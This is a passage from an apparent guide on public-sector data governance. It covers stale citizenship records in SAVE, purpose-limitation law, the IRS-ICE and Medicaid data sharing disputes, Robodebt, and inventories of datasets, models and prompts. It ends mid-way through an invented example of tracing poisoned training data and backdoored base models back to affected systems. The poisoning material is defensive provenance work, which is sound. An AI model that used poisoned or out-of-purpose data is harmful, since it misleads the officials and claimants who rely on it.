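| A fault in data processing | The original forms look normal, the processed values do not, and the change follows a software update |
| A real change in the population | Independent figures, such as rent statistics, move in the same direction |
| An attack | The unusual records come from a few accounts or sources, fail checks against outside evidence, or have no case file |

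An attacker might time false records to coincide with a new law, so a matching date does not prove that the records are genuine. The agency should verify a sample of the new claims. Provenance records and hashes can help show whether someone altered old records or only added new ones.

### Citizenship checks through SAVE

The Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) system is a US service that checks immigration status and citizenship. Court papers describe it as matching records and passing some cases to analysts, not as a machine-learning model. It is still a good test case because its errors came largely from stale facts about people, and a model trained on the same records would have learned from those facts.

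The Department of Homeland Security had long used SAVE mainly to check whether immigrants were eligible for public benefits. In May 2025, it connected the system to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, and let states check voters in bulk. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026) that those records go out of date because people who become citizens do not have to tell the Social Security Administration until they request a replacement card or claim a benefit. Someone who got a Social Security number as a foreign student may therefore remain listed as a noncitizen for decades after naturalising.

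In internal documents from July and September 2025, DHS warned that inaccurate Social Security data could cause "incomplete or false results". According to the policy institute CBPP, the Social Security Administration has long said that its citizenship data can be outdated and does "not provide definitive information on U.S. citizenship". The League of Women Voters, which brought the case, adds that records are incomplete for citizens born before 1981, but that is missing data rather than stale data.

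Both the court and the Department of Justice's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026) describe the stages of the check.

1. A state uploads each voter's name, date of birth and full or partial Social Security number.
2. SAVE looks for a match in the Social Security records. If they list the voter as a citizen, the check ends there.
3. If they do not, and a DHS identification number is available, SAVE searches 16 other government systems.
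4. If none of those confirms citizenship, an analyst reviews the case.

The Social Security file returns a citizenship code. The court's list of returned fields includes no date for that code, so a state could not tell a recent entry from one made forty years ago. The later stages can correct a stale code, but they require the DHS number, which states do not normally collect from voters. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune obtained an email in which a federal official explained that some of the most accurate citizenship information was in DHS's own records, which SAVE could not search without that number.

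The two newsrooms also collected results from local election offices. Texas had checked more than 18 million voters, and SAVE had flagged 2,724 as potential noncitizens.

| Place | Voters flagged | Proved citizens, or removed from a revised list |
|---|---|---|
| Denton County, Texas | 84 | 12 (14%) |
| Travis County, Texas | 97 | 11 (11%) |
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 558 (81%) |
| Boone County, Missouri | 74 | 41 (55%) |

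Across the 97 Texas counties that supplied data, more than 5% of flagged voters proved to be citizens. This is a minimum, because people who never answered a letter may be citizens too. In Denton County, 12 people proved their citizenship and 14 had stated on their registration forms that they were not citizens. Nobody established the status of the other 58, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 14% to 83%. In Travis County, 25% of those flagged had already proved their citizenship, according to a later claim that the court cited and Texas did not dispute.

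The widest estimate comes from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank. It found that SAVE had flagged 0.018% of the voters checked and that 22% of those flagged were citizens, with the real share "likely higher", according to *1 in 5 'potential noncitizens' flagged by DHS database are citizens* (Stella, 2026). SAVE therefore wrongly flagged about 1 in 25,000 of the voters it checked, but at least 1 in 5 of those it flagged. Both rates are what one would expect if records listing someone as a noncitizen are often out of date, while those listing someone as a citizen are usually still correct.

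An official accuracy figure can look much better than this. The Washington Times (2026) reported that DHS had lowered SAVE's accuracy target from 99% to 97%, and that measured accuracy fell from 99% in 2024 to 98% in 2025. That figure measures how often staff verified records correctly in manual reviews, not what share of flagged voters were citizens.

The government replies that SAVE "never definitively asserts that a person is not a U.S. citizen". The Department of Justice argues that SAVE reports only whether the government can confirm citizenship, and that the states decide what to do next. Brian Broderick, who leads the division that runs SAVE, acknowledged to ProPublica and The Texas Tribune that the system cannot always find the latest information on people born abroad, but he also said that the next step is up to the states.

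SAVE is useful for confirming that someone is a citizen, and this account fairly describes what its answer means, but not how officials used it. DHS's standard agreement tells states to ask voters for proof after any response other than "U.S. citizen". Texas gave people 30 days, and some citizens who sent nothing by then lost their registrations. Missouri told local officials to temporarily block flagged voters from voting, before anyone had confirmed the results. Broderick also said at a conference that DHS receives the names of flagged voters for possible criminal investigation.

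Officials could have checked a second source before writing to voters. When Potter County, Texas, asked the state's driver-licensing department, the county learned that three of its nine flagged voters had proof of citizenship on file. In Missouri, a voter whom SAVE had flagged in October 2025 was identified as a citizen in a later search, after DHS had gained access to passport records. An expiry rule for "not a citizen" would have required this kind of check.

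In June 2026 the court blocked the expanded system because of how the agencies had shared the data, but did not rule on the claims about accuracy. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court allowed use of the system again in September while the case continues. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, objecting that the majority had not considered possible harms, such as states cancelling the registrations of recently naturalised citizens.

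The Social Security Administration has since begun to correct its file. In October 2026 it announced that it had added 17 million dates of death and filled in missing citizenship information in about 25 million records, according to *Social Security Administration Corrects Nearly 15% of Active Social Security Numbers* (2026). It was still correcting another 8.5 million records with the wrong citizenship status. The announcement does not separate people whose status had changed from those whose status was entered incorrectly. *SSA ‘corrects’ millions of Social Security Number database files* (Robles, 2026) reported that at least one group had raised concerns about the work.

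The 25 million additions came through SAVE, which relies on Social Security records. Many of them are probably right, since DHS holds the naturalisation files, but agreement between the two systems will no longer be independent evidence that an entry is correct. Unless the agencies kept the date each status was last known to be true, an entry copied in 2026 from a much older file will look new in both systems.

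## Detecting data used outside its purpose

Data can be current, accurate and correctly signed but still wrong for a task. Data is out of purpose if it was not lawfully collected for the task it is used for, or if it cannot serve that task accurately. This calls for separate checks of permission, which is whether a public body may use the data for the task, and fitness, which is whether the data can answer the task's question.

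| Use | Permission | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| The benefits agency checks this month's payslip to decide this month's claim | Yes | Yes |
| It uses a yearly income total, under a law that allows the check, to work out a fortnightly benefit | Yes | No |
| It uses calls to its debt-advice line to predict who will miss a rent payment | Probably not | Quite possibly |
| A state treats a decades-old citizenship code as proof that a voter is not a citizen | Disputed in court | No |

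The case in the third row is the most tempting, because the model may work well and its test results won't show that the agency had no right to build it. In the second row, a lawyer may approve a calculation that is wrong for thousands of people.

### The purpose rule in the EU and the UK

Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, requires bodies to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and forbids further use that is incompatible with them. A new purpose is therefore lawful if it is compatible with the old one. Article 6(4) lists what a body must consider when it decides this:

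- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context of collection, especially the relationship between the person and the body
- the nature of the data, such as whether it concerns health or criminal convictions
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

Suppose the benefits agency wants to train its fraud-risk model on the debt-advice calls. The link between the two purposes is weak, callers were asking for help, many mentioned their health, and they could be investigated as a result. Replacing names with codes would do little about these problems, so the use is probably incompatible. The agency can skip the compatibility test if the caller consents, or if a law authorises the use and is a necessary and proportionate way to protect certain public interests, including the prevention of crime. The GDPR also treats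 research, statistics and public-interest archiving as compatible if suitable safeguards are in place. Training the fraud model is hard to justify as statistics because, under the regulation's recitals, statistical results should not support decisions about particular individuals, and a fraud score does.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 kept the same five considerations but moved them to a new Article 8A of the UK GDPR, in force since February 2026. The Act also added a list of purposes that count as compatible without the test, including detecting, investigating or preventing crime, safeguarding vulnerable people, responding to emergencies and collecting tax. Ministers can add to the list by regulations.

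Under the UK rules, the agency could argue that training on the debt-advice calls is necessary for detecting crime. If the training is necessary, the weak link and the callers' expectations no longer matter to compatibility. To show that it is, the agency would have to explain why the 200,000 past claims are not enough. If it originally relied on the callers' consent, it must also show that it cannot reasonably be expected to ask them again. Even if the new use is compatible, the agency still needs a lawful basis for it.

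### Routine uses in the United States

The US Privacy Act of 1974 generally stops a federal agency from disclosing a person's record without written consent, with some exceptions. One is for a "routine use", which the Act defines as a use for a purpose "compatible with the purpose for which it was collected". Each agency writes its own routine uses and publishes them in the Federal Register, with 30 days for comment on new ones.

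The Act does not list factors for judging compatibility. In *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service* (1989), a federal appeals court required a "meaningful degree of convergence" between the purpose of collection and the purpose of disclosure, and held that a general interest in law enforcement was too broad to meet that standard. An agency may be able to avoid the compatibility question by using another exception. Staff of the agency that holds the record may see it if they need it for their duties, and a law enforcement body may obtain it through a written request from its head that specifies the record and the activity. The Act protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents.

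### Statement 13 of Australia's AI technical standard

In the Australian Government's technical standard for AI, one requirement covers both whether data is fit for purpose and whether its use is permitted. Under criterion 44 of *Statement 13*, which deals with the supply of data to AI systems, agencies must identify the purpose for using data. According to the accompanying text, they should also establish which data is fit for purpose and keep proposed uses within "the original limits of the consent". A dedicated team should maintain a register of how the agency is using data and show that this use complies with the consent.

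Under criterion 47, on maintaining and reusing data, agencies would need to monitor and address any expansion in scope. However, this is a "should" requirement, unlike criterion 44, which is a "must". Out-of-purpose use usually begins with reuse, so the standard is weaker where the risk is greater. The standard's reliance on consent is also awkward for government. A taxpayer who files a return because the law requires it has not given consent, and statute limits how that return can be used.

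### Tax records and immigration enforcement

US tax law limits the purposes for which agencies may use tax information. After the Watergate scandal, Congress barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing this information with other agencies except under strict conditions. Section 6103(i)(2) of the tax code allows disclosure for criminal investigations unrelated to tax. The requesting agency must give the taxpayer's name and address, and the recipients must be "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation and may use the information only for that investigation.

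In April 2025 the IRS signed an agreement to share information with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that arrests and deports people. ICE then asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. The IRS disclosed 47,289, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026).

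For 42,695 of these, the IRS matched a name and taxpayer number but never compared the address ICE had supplied with its own records. Its procedure required only a five- or nine-digit number in the address field. The number did not have to be a real ZIP code, according to Raymond (2026) in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*. Some entries read "Unknown Address".

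Bramwell (2026) explains in *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* that the address requirement exists so that an agency can open confidential tax records only for people it has already identified. Without it, an agency could submit a list of names and see what came back, so the requirement is more than a formality even though ICE wanted addresses in the first place.

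The government bases its case on the wording of the section, which protects "taxpayer return information" but excludes a taxpayer's identity, including the mailing address, from that term. The IRS "shall disclose" information outside that term on a valid request, so the government argues that sharing is compulsory. Shaw reports in *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing* that, in the Massachusetts case, the government also argues that the agreement covers only people under final removal orders and that noncitizens must already give the department their current address. On the requirement of personal engagement, the government told a judge that an officer could be engaged in an investigation that begins with "a high-level view of agency data".

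The challengers reply that one ICE employee received all of the roughly 47,000 addresses and could not have been personally engaged in that many investigations. At one hour each and 1,600 working hours a year, the investigations would take one person about 30 years. The challengers also argue that the IRS assured immigrants for decades that it would not use their tax information for immigration enforcement, and that breaking this assurance discourages people from filing.

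In February 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the agreement, as written, was probably lawful, because the section permits the disclosure of addresses on a valid request. On 8 September another of its panels upheld an order blocking the procedure the IRS had used, which required no address and did not limit who received the information. The rulings are consistent because the agreement required valid requests but the procedure did not check for them, so an auditor who read only the agreement would have missed the problem.

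The scale of the violation depends on which disclosures one counts. The IRS estimates that fewer than 5% of the disclosures, or under 2,400, followed a request with a potentially incomplete or insufficient address. The trial judge wrote that the IRS had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times", once for each record it disclosed without checking the address. The judge's figure better measures whether the control worked, because the IRS would have released the other 40,000 records whatever the address field contained.

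In February 2026 a court in Massachusetts separately barred ICE from using the addresses it already had. It found that ICE was not "organizationally capable" of keeping data for criminal investigations separate from civil enforcement. The government appealed, and at the October hearing the judges repeatedly suggested that its reading of the law could let it target nearly anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

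### Medicaid records

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) and the states run Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. CMS had long said publicly that it used patients' personal information only to run its health programmes, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had a policy since at least 2013 of not using such data for immigration enforcement. Despite this, CMS began sharing the data in June 2025. In July the agencies signed an agreement that appeared to give ICE access to all information about every patient, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

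That order, issued on 12 August, blocked the use of data from 20 states. The judge, Vince Chhabria, faulted the agencies for dropping a policy people relied on without weighing the damage to Medicaid or considering a narrower request, such as addresses alone. He did not find the sharing categorically unlawful.

The agencies then published their reasons, and on 29 December the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued a second order. The government cited a statute under which any agency's information on the identity and location of noncitizens "shall be made available" on request. The states, by then 22, argued that the statute let the government request the data but did not require agencies to provide it, and that privacy and health laws restricted disclosure. Judge Chhabria mostly sided with the government. He reasoned that an entitlement to request data would be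 meaningless if the other agency could refuse, and that the Privacy Act and health privacy rules have exceptions for law enforcement.

The second order allows CMS to share these states' data with ICE only about people who are not lawfully in the country, and only their citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number. If CMS cannot separate this information from other patients' data or from health records, it may not share any of it.

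A data team could turn this rule into a filter on rows and columns, but CMS failed to apply it. In January 2026 it sent ICE a file on millions of people, including many who were in the country legally, and another on refugees in Minnesota that included US citizens. NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports that ICE passed data on to Palantir, a data analytics firm whose software shows ICE agents the addresses of people who may be subject to deportation. Palantir says it has purged the dataset.

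In late May the judge paused the sharing. CMS later resent ICE the same large file by mistake, while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit. ICE deleted it, searched more widely and found that half a dozen users still had copies of the January version. An ICE official told the court that it was technically difficult to promise that staff had found "every possible variation of the file". A search by hash finds only exact copies, so it would miss a copy from which somebody had removed a column.

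On 3 September, Judge Chhabria ruled that ICE may not have the Medicaid data of people with valid visas (Becker's, *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*). He told the two sides to work out terms to protect others in the country lawfully but temporarily. Courts do not always intervene this early. A New York judge refused to block a wider plan to share aid recipients' information because the nonprofits challenging it had not shown irreparable harm (Law360, *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*).

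The two disputes are about permission. The addresses were probably quite useful for finding people, which is why ICE wanted them.

### Robodebt and the yearly average

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the opposite problem. From 2015 to 2019 the government looked for overpaid benefits by comparing the income people had reported to the benefits agency with their tax office records. Those records generally covered a whole year or a long period of employment, while benefits depended on income in each fortnight. The scheme spread the recorded income evenly over the fortnights and treated the result as what the person had earned in each one.

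Suppose a person earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and earns nothing in the next 13 while on benefit. Averaging the yearly total of A$26,000 gives an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight.

Suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200 (a simplified rule, not the Australian one). For an income x between A$200 and A$1,400, the payment is

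B(x) = 600 − 0.5 × (x − 200)

The person truthfully reported no income and correctly received A$600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or A$7,800 in total. Using the averaged income gives a payment of B(1,000) = A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in total. The calculation therefore produces a debt of A$5,200, although the person owes nothing.

A better formula would not fix this. A second person who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, claimed for the same 13 fortnights and hid the income really would owe A$5,200. Both people have the same yearly total, so no calculation based on that total alone can be right for both. This gives a general test of whether data is fit for a purpose, and applying it takes no knowledge of the law or machine learning. If two people can have identical data but different correct answers, the data alone is not enough to decide the question.

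Averaging can also miss real debts. Someone on benefit all year who earns A$400 one fortnight and nothing the next should receive A$500 and A$600 in turn. Their average income is A$200 a fortnight, at which the full A$600 is due every time. If they declared no income, they would be overpaid A$1,300 over the year, and the calculation would find no overpayment.

A mismatch in the yearly totals could still have been a good reason to ask for payslips, but the scheme made recipients disprove the averaged figure, sometimes for work they had done years earlier. Those who did not reply or could not find the evidence were left with a debt based on the average.

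The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that the social services department had internal legal advice in 2014 that averaging in this way did not fit the legislation. The scheme cost about A$971 million to run and unwind and saved about A$406 million, a net loss of A$565 million. The Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021 put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, raised against about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid back A$751 million. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

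A small trial could have exposed the error. Officials needed only to take a few hundred closed cases with payslips on file, calculate each debt once from the payslips and once from the average, and count how often the two amounts matched.

### Checking purposes automatically

A public body that runs thousands of queries a week can have lawyers decide once what each dataset may be used for and let software apply their decisions, since lawyers cannot review every query.

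1. **Attach purposes to the data.** The data custodian lists the permitted purposes for each dataset, with the law, notice or agreement behind each one. Columns may need separate lists, since a phone number and a diagnosis in the same table rarely have the same permitted uses.
2. **Declare a purpose.** Anyone who runs a query or a training job chooses a purpose from the agency's list and gives a case or project number.
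3. **Compare the two.** If a job reads datasets with permitted purposes P₁ to Pₙ, the declared purpose u must be in all of them:

   u ∈ P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

Any new file a job creates may be used only for the purposes that all its sources allow, so that copying a table doesn't remove its limits. Software audits the logs by comparing what each job read with what its user declared.

At the benefits agency, the claims might carry two purposes, "deciding claims" and "detecting benefit fraud". The tax authority's income records might carry only "deciding claims", and the debt-advice calls only "giving debt advice".

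| Request | Declared purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one claim with the tax records | Deciding claims | Allowed |
| Train the fraud-risk model on past claims | Detecting benefit fraud | Allowed |
| Add tax records to the training data | Detecting benefit fraud | Stopped |
| Add debt-advice calls to the training data | Detecting benefit fraud | Stopped |

A stopped request may still be lawful. If the agreement with the tax authority does allow fraud detection, the custodian should correct the list and record why.

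The comparison cannot detect a false declaration, which is why the fourth step matters. An analyst could declare "deciding claims", export the claims and the tax records separately, and join them on a laptop. No single query would contain the join, but the log would show one user exporting the same 200,000 claimant numbers from both datasets within an hour. Volume is another clue, since deciding one claim should not require 40,000 records. A rule that flagged any recipient of more than a few hundred addresses for "personal" investigations would have flagged the IRS disclosures immediately. The log does not record what happens to a file after it leaves the agency's systems, as the search for copies at ICE illustrates.

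Automatic checking has worked on a large scale in industry. *Bootstrapping Privacy Compliance in Big Data Systems* (Sen, Guha and colleagues, 2014) describes a system at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Privacy staff wrote rules in a simple formal language, for instance that no program may use full IP addresses for advertising. Software then labelled the data in each processing job and traced where it went. Every day, the system checked millions of lines of changing code written by several thousand developers. This is good evidence that checks can keep pace with a big organisation, but it comes from people who helped to build the system. Microsoft also controlled all the code, whereas a government has to follow data between departments with different software and lists of purposes.

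The IRS procedure was also an automatic check, and it approved requests as long as they contained any five digits. Before relying on a check, an agency should test it with requests it should refuse, such as one with "Unknown Address" in the address field.

A list of permitted purposes does not show whether a dataset is suitable for a particular task. The Robodebt calculation would have passed a purpose check if the tax records had been listed for "deciding claims". The custodian can also record a few facts about each dataset for software to compare with the task's requirements, such as the period each figure covers, the people the dataset leaves out and the date it was last known to be true. The software would then reject a dataset of annual figures for a task that needs fortnightly income.

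### What "service improvement" does to the check

Suppose somebody adds "service improvement" to the permitted purposes of all three datasets. An analyst who wants to train the fraud-risk model on tax records and debt-advice calls can now declare that purpose, because catching more fraud arguably improves the service. The software then allows both of the requests it previously stopped. It might also allow addresses to be sent to another department, if cooperation between departments counts as an improvement. The software is working as before, and its log will show full compliance.

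EU regulators warned against such wording in a 2013 opinion on purpose limitation, which gave "improving users' experience" and "future research" as examples of purposes usually too vague to count as specific. The second Medicaid order reached a similar result under US administrative law. Chhabria blocked the parts of the new policies that went beyond basic details because they were "totally unclear" about what else ICE could obtain and why. The government had said at a hearing that the policy covered only people who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, but in its later brief it said that the policy did not rule out data on citizens. Software could not have enforced the policy because the government had given conflicting accounts of whom it covered.

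A custodian can test a proposed purpose by trying to name a realistic request that it would rule out. "Service improvement" fails this test, but "measuring how long callers wait, by office and month" passes, and an agency can list several such purposes if it needs them. If purposes are very narrow, staff who are constantly refused will start to choose whichever purpose gets their request approved. Auditors should check how often people rerun the same query under a different purpose after a refusal.

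### Whether the limit binds a trained model

Training a model on personal data is a use of that data, so the purpose rule clearly applies to the training run. Lawyers and regulators disagree about whether the rule still applies if the agency later wants to use the trained weights for something else.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a large language model does not store personal data, so unlawful training does not necessarily make later use of the model unlawful. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, was more cautious in an opinion that December. It held that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. Regulators must judge this case by case. If the model is not anonymous, unlawful training may affect the lawfulness of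 its later use. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, but it does apply to any new personal data put into the model.

Rainer Mühlhoff and Hannah Ruschemeier, in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, argue that this leaves out the main danger. A model trained on patients who volunteered for research might let an insurer predict illness in people who never took part, even if nobody could recover a single patient's record from it. They propose limiting the purposes the model itself can be used for, with limits that would bind anyone who acquires the model.

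The benefits agency's fraud-risk model is a logistic regression with a few dozen weights, which reveal almost nothing about any one of 200,000 claimants, so it is probably anonymous. On the Board's view, the agency could give the weights to a police force without breaching the purpose limit on the claims. The police would still need a lawful reason to use the data of each person they scored, which would partly limit their use of the model. The model would also be poorly suited to police work, because it was trained to predict which benefit claims investigators labelled as fraud, not who commits crimes in general.

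US regulators have sometimes applied their orders to models as well as data. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete the face recognition models it had developed with users' photos, as well as photos it should no longer have held. The orders against ICE are less explicit about models. The second Medicaid order lets ICE use only the permitted basic details for immigration enforcement, and the Massachusetts order forbids "relying on" the tax information. Ranking cases with a model trained on those addresses would arguably count as relying on them, but no judge has had to decide that in either dispute.

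Until the law is clearer, an agency can apply the same rule to models as to copied tables and use a model only for purposes permitted for all its training data. This is stricter than the Board requires. It also depends on records of which datasets went into each model, because without them the agency cannot tell which limits it might be breaking.

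## What an inventory of datasets, models and prompts should record

An inventory is a maintained list of datasets, models and prompts that shows which depends on which. If a benefits agency learns that someone poisoned one of its data sources, or that it had no permission to use a dataset for fraud detection, it can use the inventory to find every model trained on that data.

| Record | Question it answers | Example at the benefits agency |
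|---|---|---|
| Inventory | What does the agency have, and what depends on it? | Version 2 of the staff assistant uses the bought documents and version 9 of the system prompt |
| Public register | What does the agency use AI for? | An assistant helps caseworkers find benefit rules |
| Provenance record | Where did this item come from, and what happened to it? | A program extracted the lodger guidance from a PDF on 5 March |
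| Change log | Who changed what, and when? | A policy officer edited the system prompt on 3 September |

People most often confuse an inventory with a public register, partly because the US government calls its register of AI uses an inventory. A single use at the IRS may involve several models and datasets, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US agencies for Congress. One dataset can also feed several uses. An official with only a register could find the staff assistant but could not tell which other systems share its training data.

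An inventory also has to keep old entries. If it shows only what is running today, it will not help the agency explain a March decision to a tribunal in September.

### What the European standard requires

In ETSI's standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. These are its main provisions on record-keeping.

| Provision | What to record or keep | Who | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
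| 5.1.2-3 | An audit trail covering the operation and life cycle of models, datasets and prompts | Developers | Shall |
| 5.2.1-1 | A comprehensive inventory of assets and their interdependencies | Developers, data custodians, operators | Shall |
| 5.2.1-2 | Processes and tools to track, authenticate and control versions of assets | Developers, data custodians, operators | Shall |
| 5.2.1-3.1 | The means to restore a "known good state" | Operators | Should |
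| 5.2.4-1.1 | Sources of training data, limitations, retention time, review frequency and likely failures | Developers | Should |
| 5.2.4-1.2 | Hashes of model components supplied to others | Developers | Shall |
| 5.2.4-2 | How they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it | Developers | Shall |
| 5.2.4-2.1 | The source of each item, such as its web address, and the date and time obtained | Developers | Should |
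| 5.2.4-3 | A log of changes to system prompts and other settings | Developers | Should |
| 5.4.2-1 | Logs of system and user actions | Operators | Shall |

The standard requires developers to record where public training data came from, but it only recommends recording the web address and date, which are among the details an investigator would need most. An entry such as "Downloaded from the public web" might meet the requirement without showing whether the developer copied a page before or after an attacker changed it. The standard recommends these details so that developers can check whether a reported attack reached their data.

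The duty to document public data also doesn't clearly cover a purchased collection, and the hash requirement covers model components, not datasets. The benefits agency could therefore meet both requirements and still be unable to show which documents it used for fine-tuning.

The provisions require developers to keep an audit trail that includes the life cycle of prompts, but only recommend logging changes to them. It is hard to see how anyone could document a prompt's life cycle without recording its changes, so an agency would be wise to treat the log as required.

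A provision on retiring systems could conflict with the need to explain old decisions. It requires developers or operators who retire a model or system to involve the data custodians and securely delete "applicable data and configuration details". If the benefits agency replaced its assistant in June and deleted the old prompt, it could not show the tribunal in September what the prompt had been in March. The word "applicable" can be read as allowing the agency to keep such material until the time for appeals has passed, and the agency should set the retention period before it retires anything.

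### Whom the standard and the UK code bind

The standard grew out of the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), and the record-keeping provisions in the two documents are nearly identical in wording. The code is voluntary and defines "shall" as "a requirement for the voluntary Code". A British council that kept no inventory would not be following the code, but that alone would not break any law.

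The European standard has more formal standing, and national standards organisations had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. But it too binds a public body, such as a benefits agency, only if a law, a contract or the body's own government's policy requires compliance. An agency can bind its suppliers by writing the provisions into their contracts, and it has good reason to make some of the recommendations ("should") mandatory ("shall") when it does.

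A contract is especially useful with a reseller. The UK government advises that organisations that sell models and components, without developing or deploying them, are probably outside the code's scope. A reseller may also know little about how the original developer made the product, so the agency should ask for the developer's records before it pays.

### Fields for datasets

Each field below should help someone prevent or investigate a particular failure.

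| Field | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| Source | The agency cannot tell whether a reported attack affected its data |
| Date obtained | The agency cannot tell whether it copied the source before or during the attack |
| Hash | Someone alters the file, or staff train a model on the wrong copy |
| Custodian | Nobody has clear authority to correct, restrict or delete the data |
| Permitted purposes | A team trains a model on data collected for something else |
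| Review date | Stale data stays in use because checking it is nobody's job |

For a bought collection, the inventory should record the source and date of each document. If it records only the seller's name and the delivery date, an agency warned about one website can only delete all 1,000,000 documents or keep them all.

A retrieval store is a dataset too, even though no model trains on it. Its contents change often, so the agency needs to record when each document was added and removed. Without those dates, it can't reconstruct which passages the assistant could have found on a particular day.

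Every entry also needs an identifier that the agency never assigns to anything else. OMB bars agencies from reusing the identifiers of retired AI uses. If an agency gave an old dataset's identifier to a new dataset, models trained on the old one would appear to have been trained on data that did not yet exist.

### Fields for models

| Field | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| Version | A supplier updates the model under the same product name, and nobody can explain why the answers changed |
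| Base model | Researchers find a backdoor in a base model, and the agency doesn't know which of its systems use it |
| Training datasets, with their versions | The agency cannot trace a poisoned or unlawfully used dataset to the models trained on it |
| Test results, with the date and the test questions | The agency restores an old model that never worked well, or cannot tell whether an update made things worse |

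Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, commissioned by the UK government, recommends a similar register for a fraud-detection model, listing the model's version, source, training datasets and any retraining. It also recommends listing the software libraries used to build or run the model, because a compromised library can affect a system even when its data is clean.

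A model's version is hard to record when the model runs on a supplier's computers. ETSI recommends that developers help operators deal with model changes, for example by letting them choose a version and giving them early access to new ones. If a supplier does neither, the agency can ask the model the same questions every week and keep the answers. A sudden change across many answers suggests an unannounced update, although the agency still won't know what the supplier changed.

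### Fields for prompts

| Field | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| Full text | Staff cannot reproduce an answer or find the sentence that caused it |
| Version, with the dates in use | A tribunal receives today's prompt instead of the one in use in March |
| Author | Nobody remembers why the prompt has a particular exception |
| Approver | One person changes thousands of answers without a check |
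| Systems using it | Staff correct the prompt in one system, but a copy elsewhere keeps the error |

The full text of a prompt should include any template, the fixed wording that software places around each question and retrieved passage. The agency should also record settings such as the number of passages the assistant retrieves. If that number drops from ten to three, the assistant may not receive the exception that decides a case. Sotiropoulos recommends backing up a chatbot's system prompts, templates, retrieval data and other settings together.

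### Why a prompt change can matter as much as a new model

The probability that a language model gives a particular answer is

P(answer | system prompt, passages, question; θ)

where θ stands for the weights. A new model changes θ and a new prompt changes the text the model receives, and either can make a wrong answer more likely than the right one.

Suppose the assistant's prompt contains the sentence "If the guidance does not settle the question, refer the caseworker to the policy team." An official replaces it with "Always give a clear answer" because caseworkers have complained about delays. Suppose also that 500 questions a week fall outside the guidance. The policy team used to settle these, and the model now guesses the answers. A test that included only questions the guidance covers would show no loss of accuracy.

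In an experiment by Gyevnár and colleagues on false research datasets, instructing agents to be rigorous and critical made about as much difference to how often they were misled as switching from the agent misled most often to the one misled least. This suggests how large the effect of a prompt edit can be, but those agents were doing research, and there is little direct evidence on how often prompt edits change official decisions.

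Prompt edits also face fewer natural checks than fine-tuning. Several people will know about fine-tuning because it needs a dataset, computing time and usually a budget, whereas one person can edit a prompt in a minute. Sotiropoulos suggests that only data scientists should have access to a chatbot's system prompt and that all updates should go through a controlled process. This protects against tampering, but a data scientist may not notice that a new sentence misstates the law, so somebody from the benefits agency's policy team should approve the wording.

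ETSI recommends treating a major system update as a new version of the model, with new security tests. It does not specify whether a prompt edit can be major, so the agency should test every edit on a fixed set of questions. If an edit changes 1% of answers, 200 random test questions would all miss the change with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. An assistant that handles 2,000 questions a day would give about 20 changed answers daily. Adding test questions on the subject of the edited sentence would help more than adding random ones.

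### Tracing a poisoned source

In this invented example, the seller of the 1,000,000 documents warns the benefits agency on 12 October that attackers began planting false pages in April on an advice website included in the collection. The agency's inventory includes these entries.

| Entry | Made from | In use |
|---|---|---|
| D3, the bought collection | 300 websites, including the advice website | Since 1 June |
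| D5, a set of 20,000 documents on housing | D3 | Since 1 July |
| M1, version 1 of the staff assistant | The supplier's base model and the agency's own guidance | Until 31 August |
| M2, version 2 of the staff assistant | The supplier's base model and D3 | Since 1 September |
| M4, a letter sorter | D5 and the agency's old letters | Since 20 September |
| M7, the fraud-risk model | 200,000 past claims | Since January |

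The letter sorter puts claimants' letters into an urgent or a routine queue.

1. **Find the datasets.** Staff search D3 by source and find 1,800 documents from the website. The dates show that the seller copied 400 of them after the attack began. D5 contains 250 of those 400, because the website was mainly about housing.

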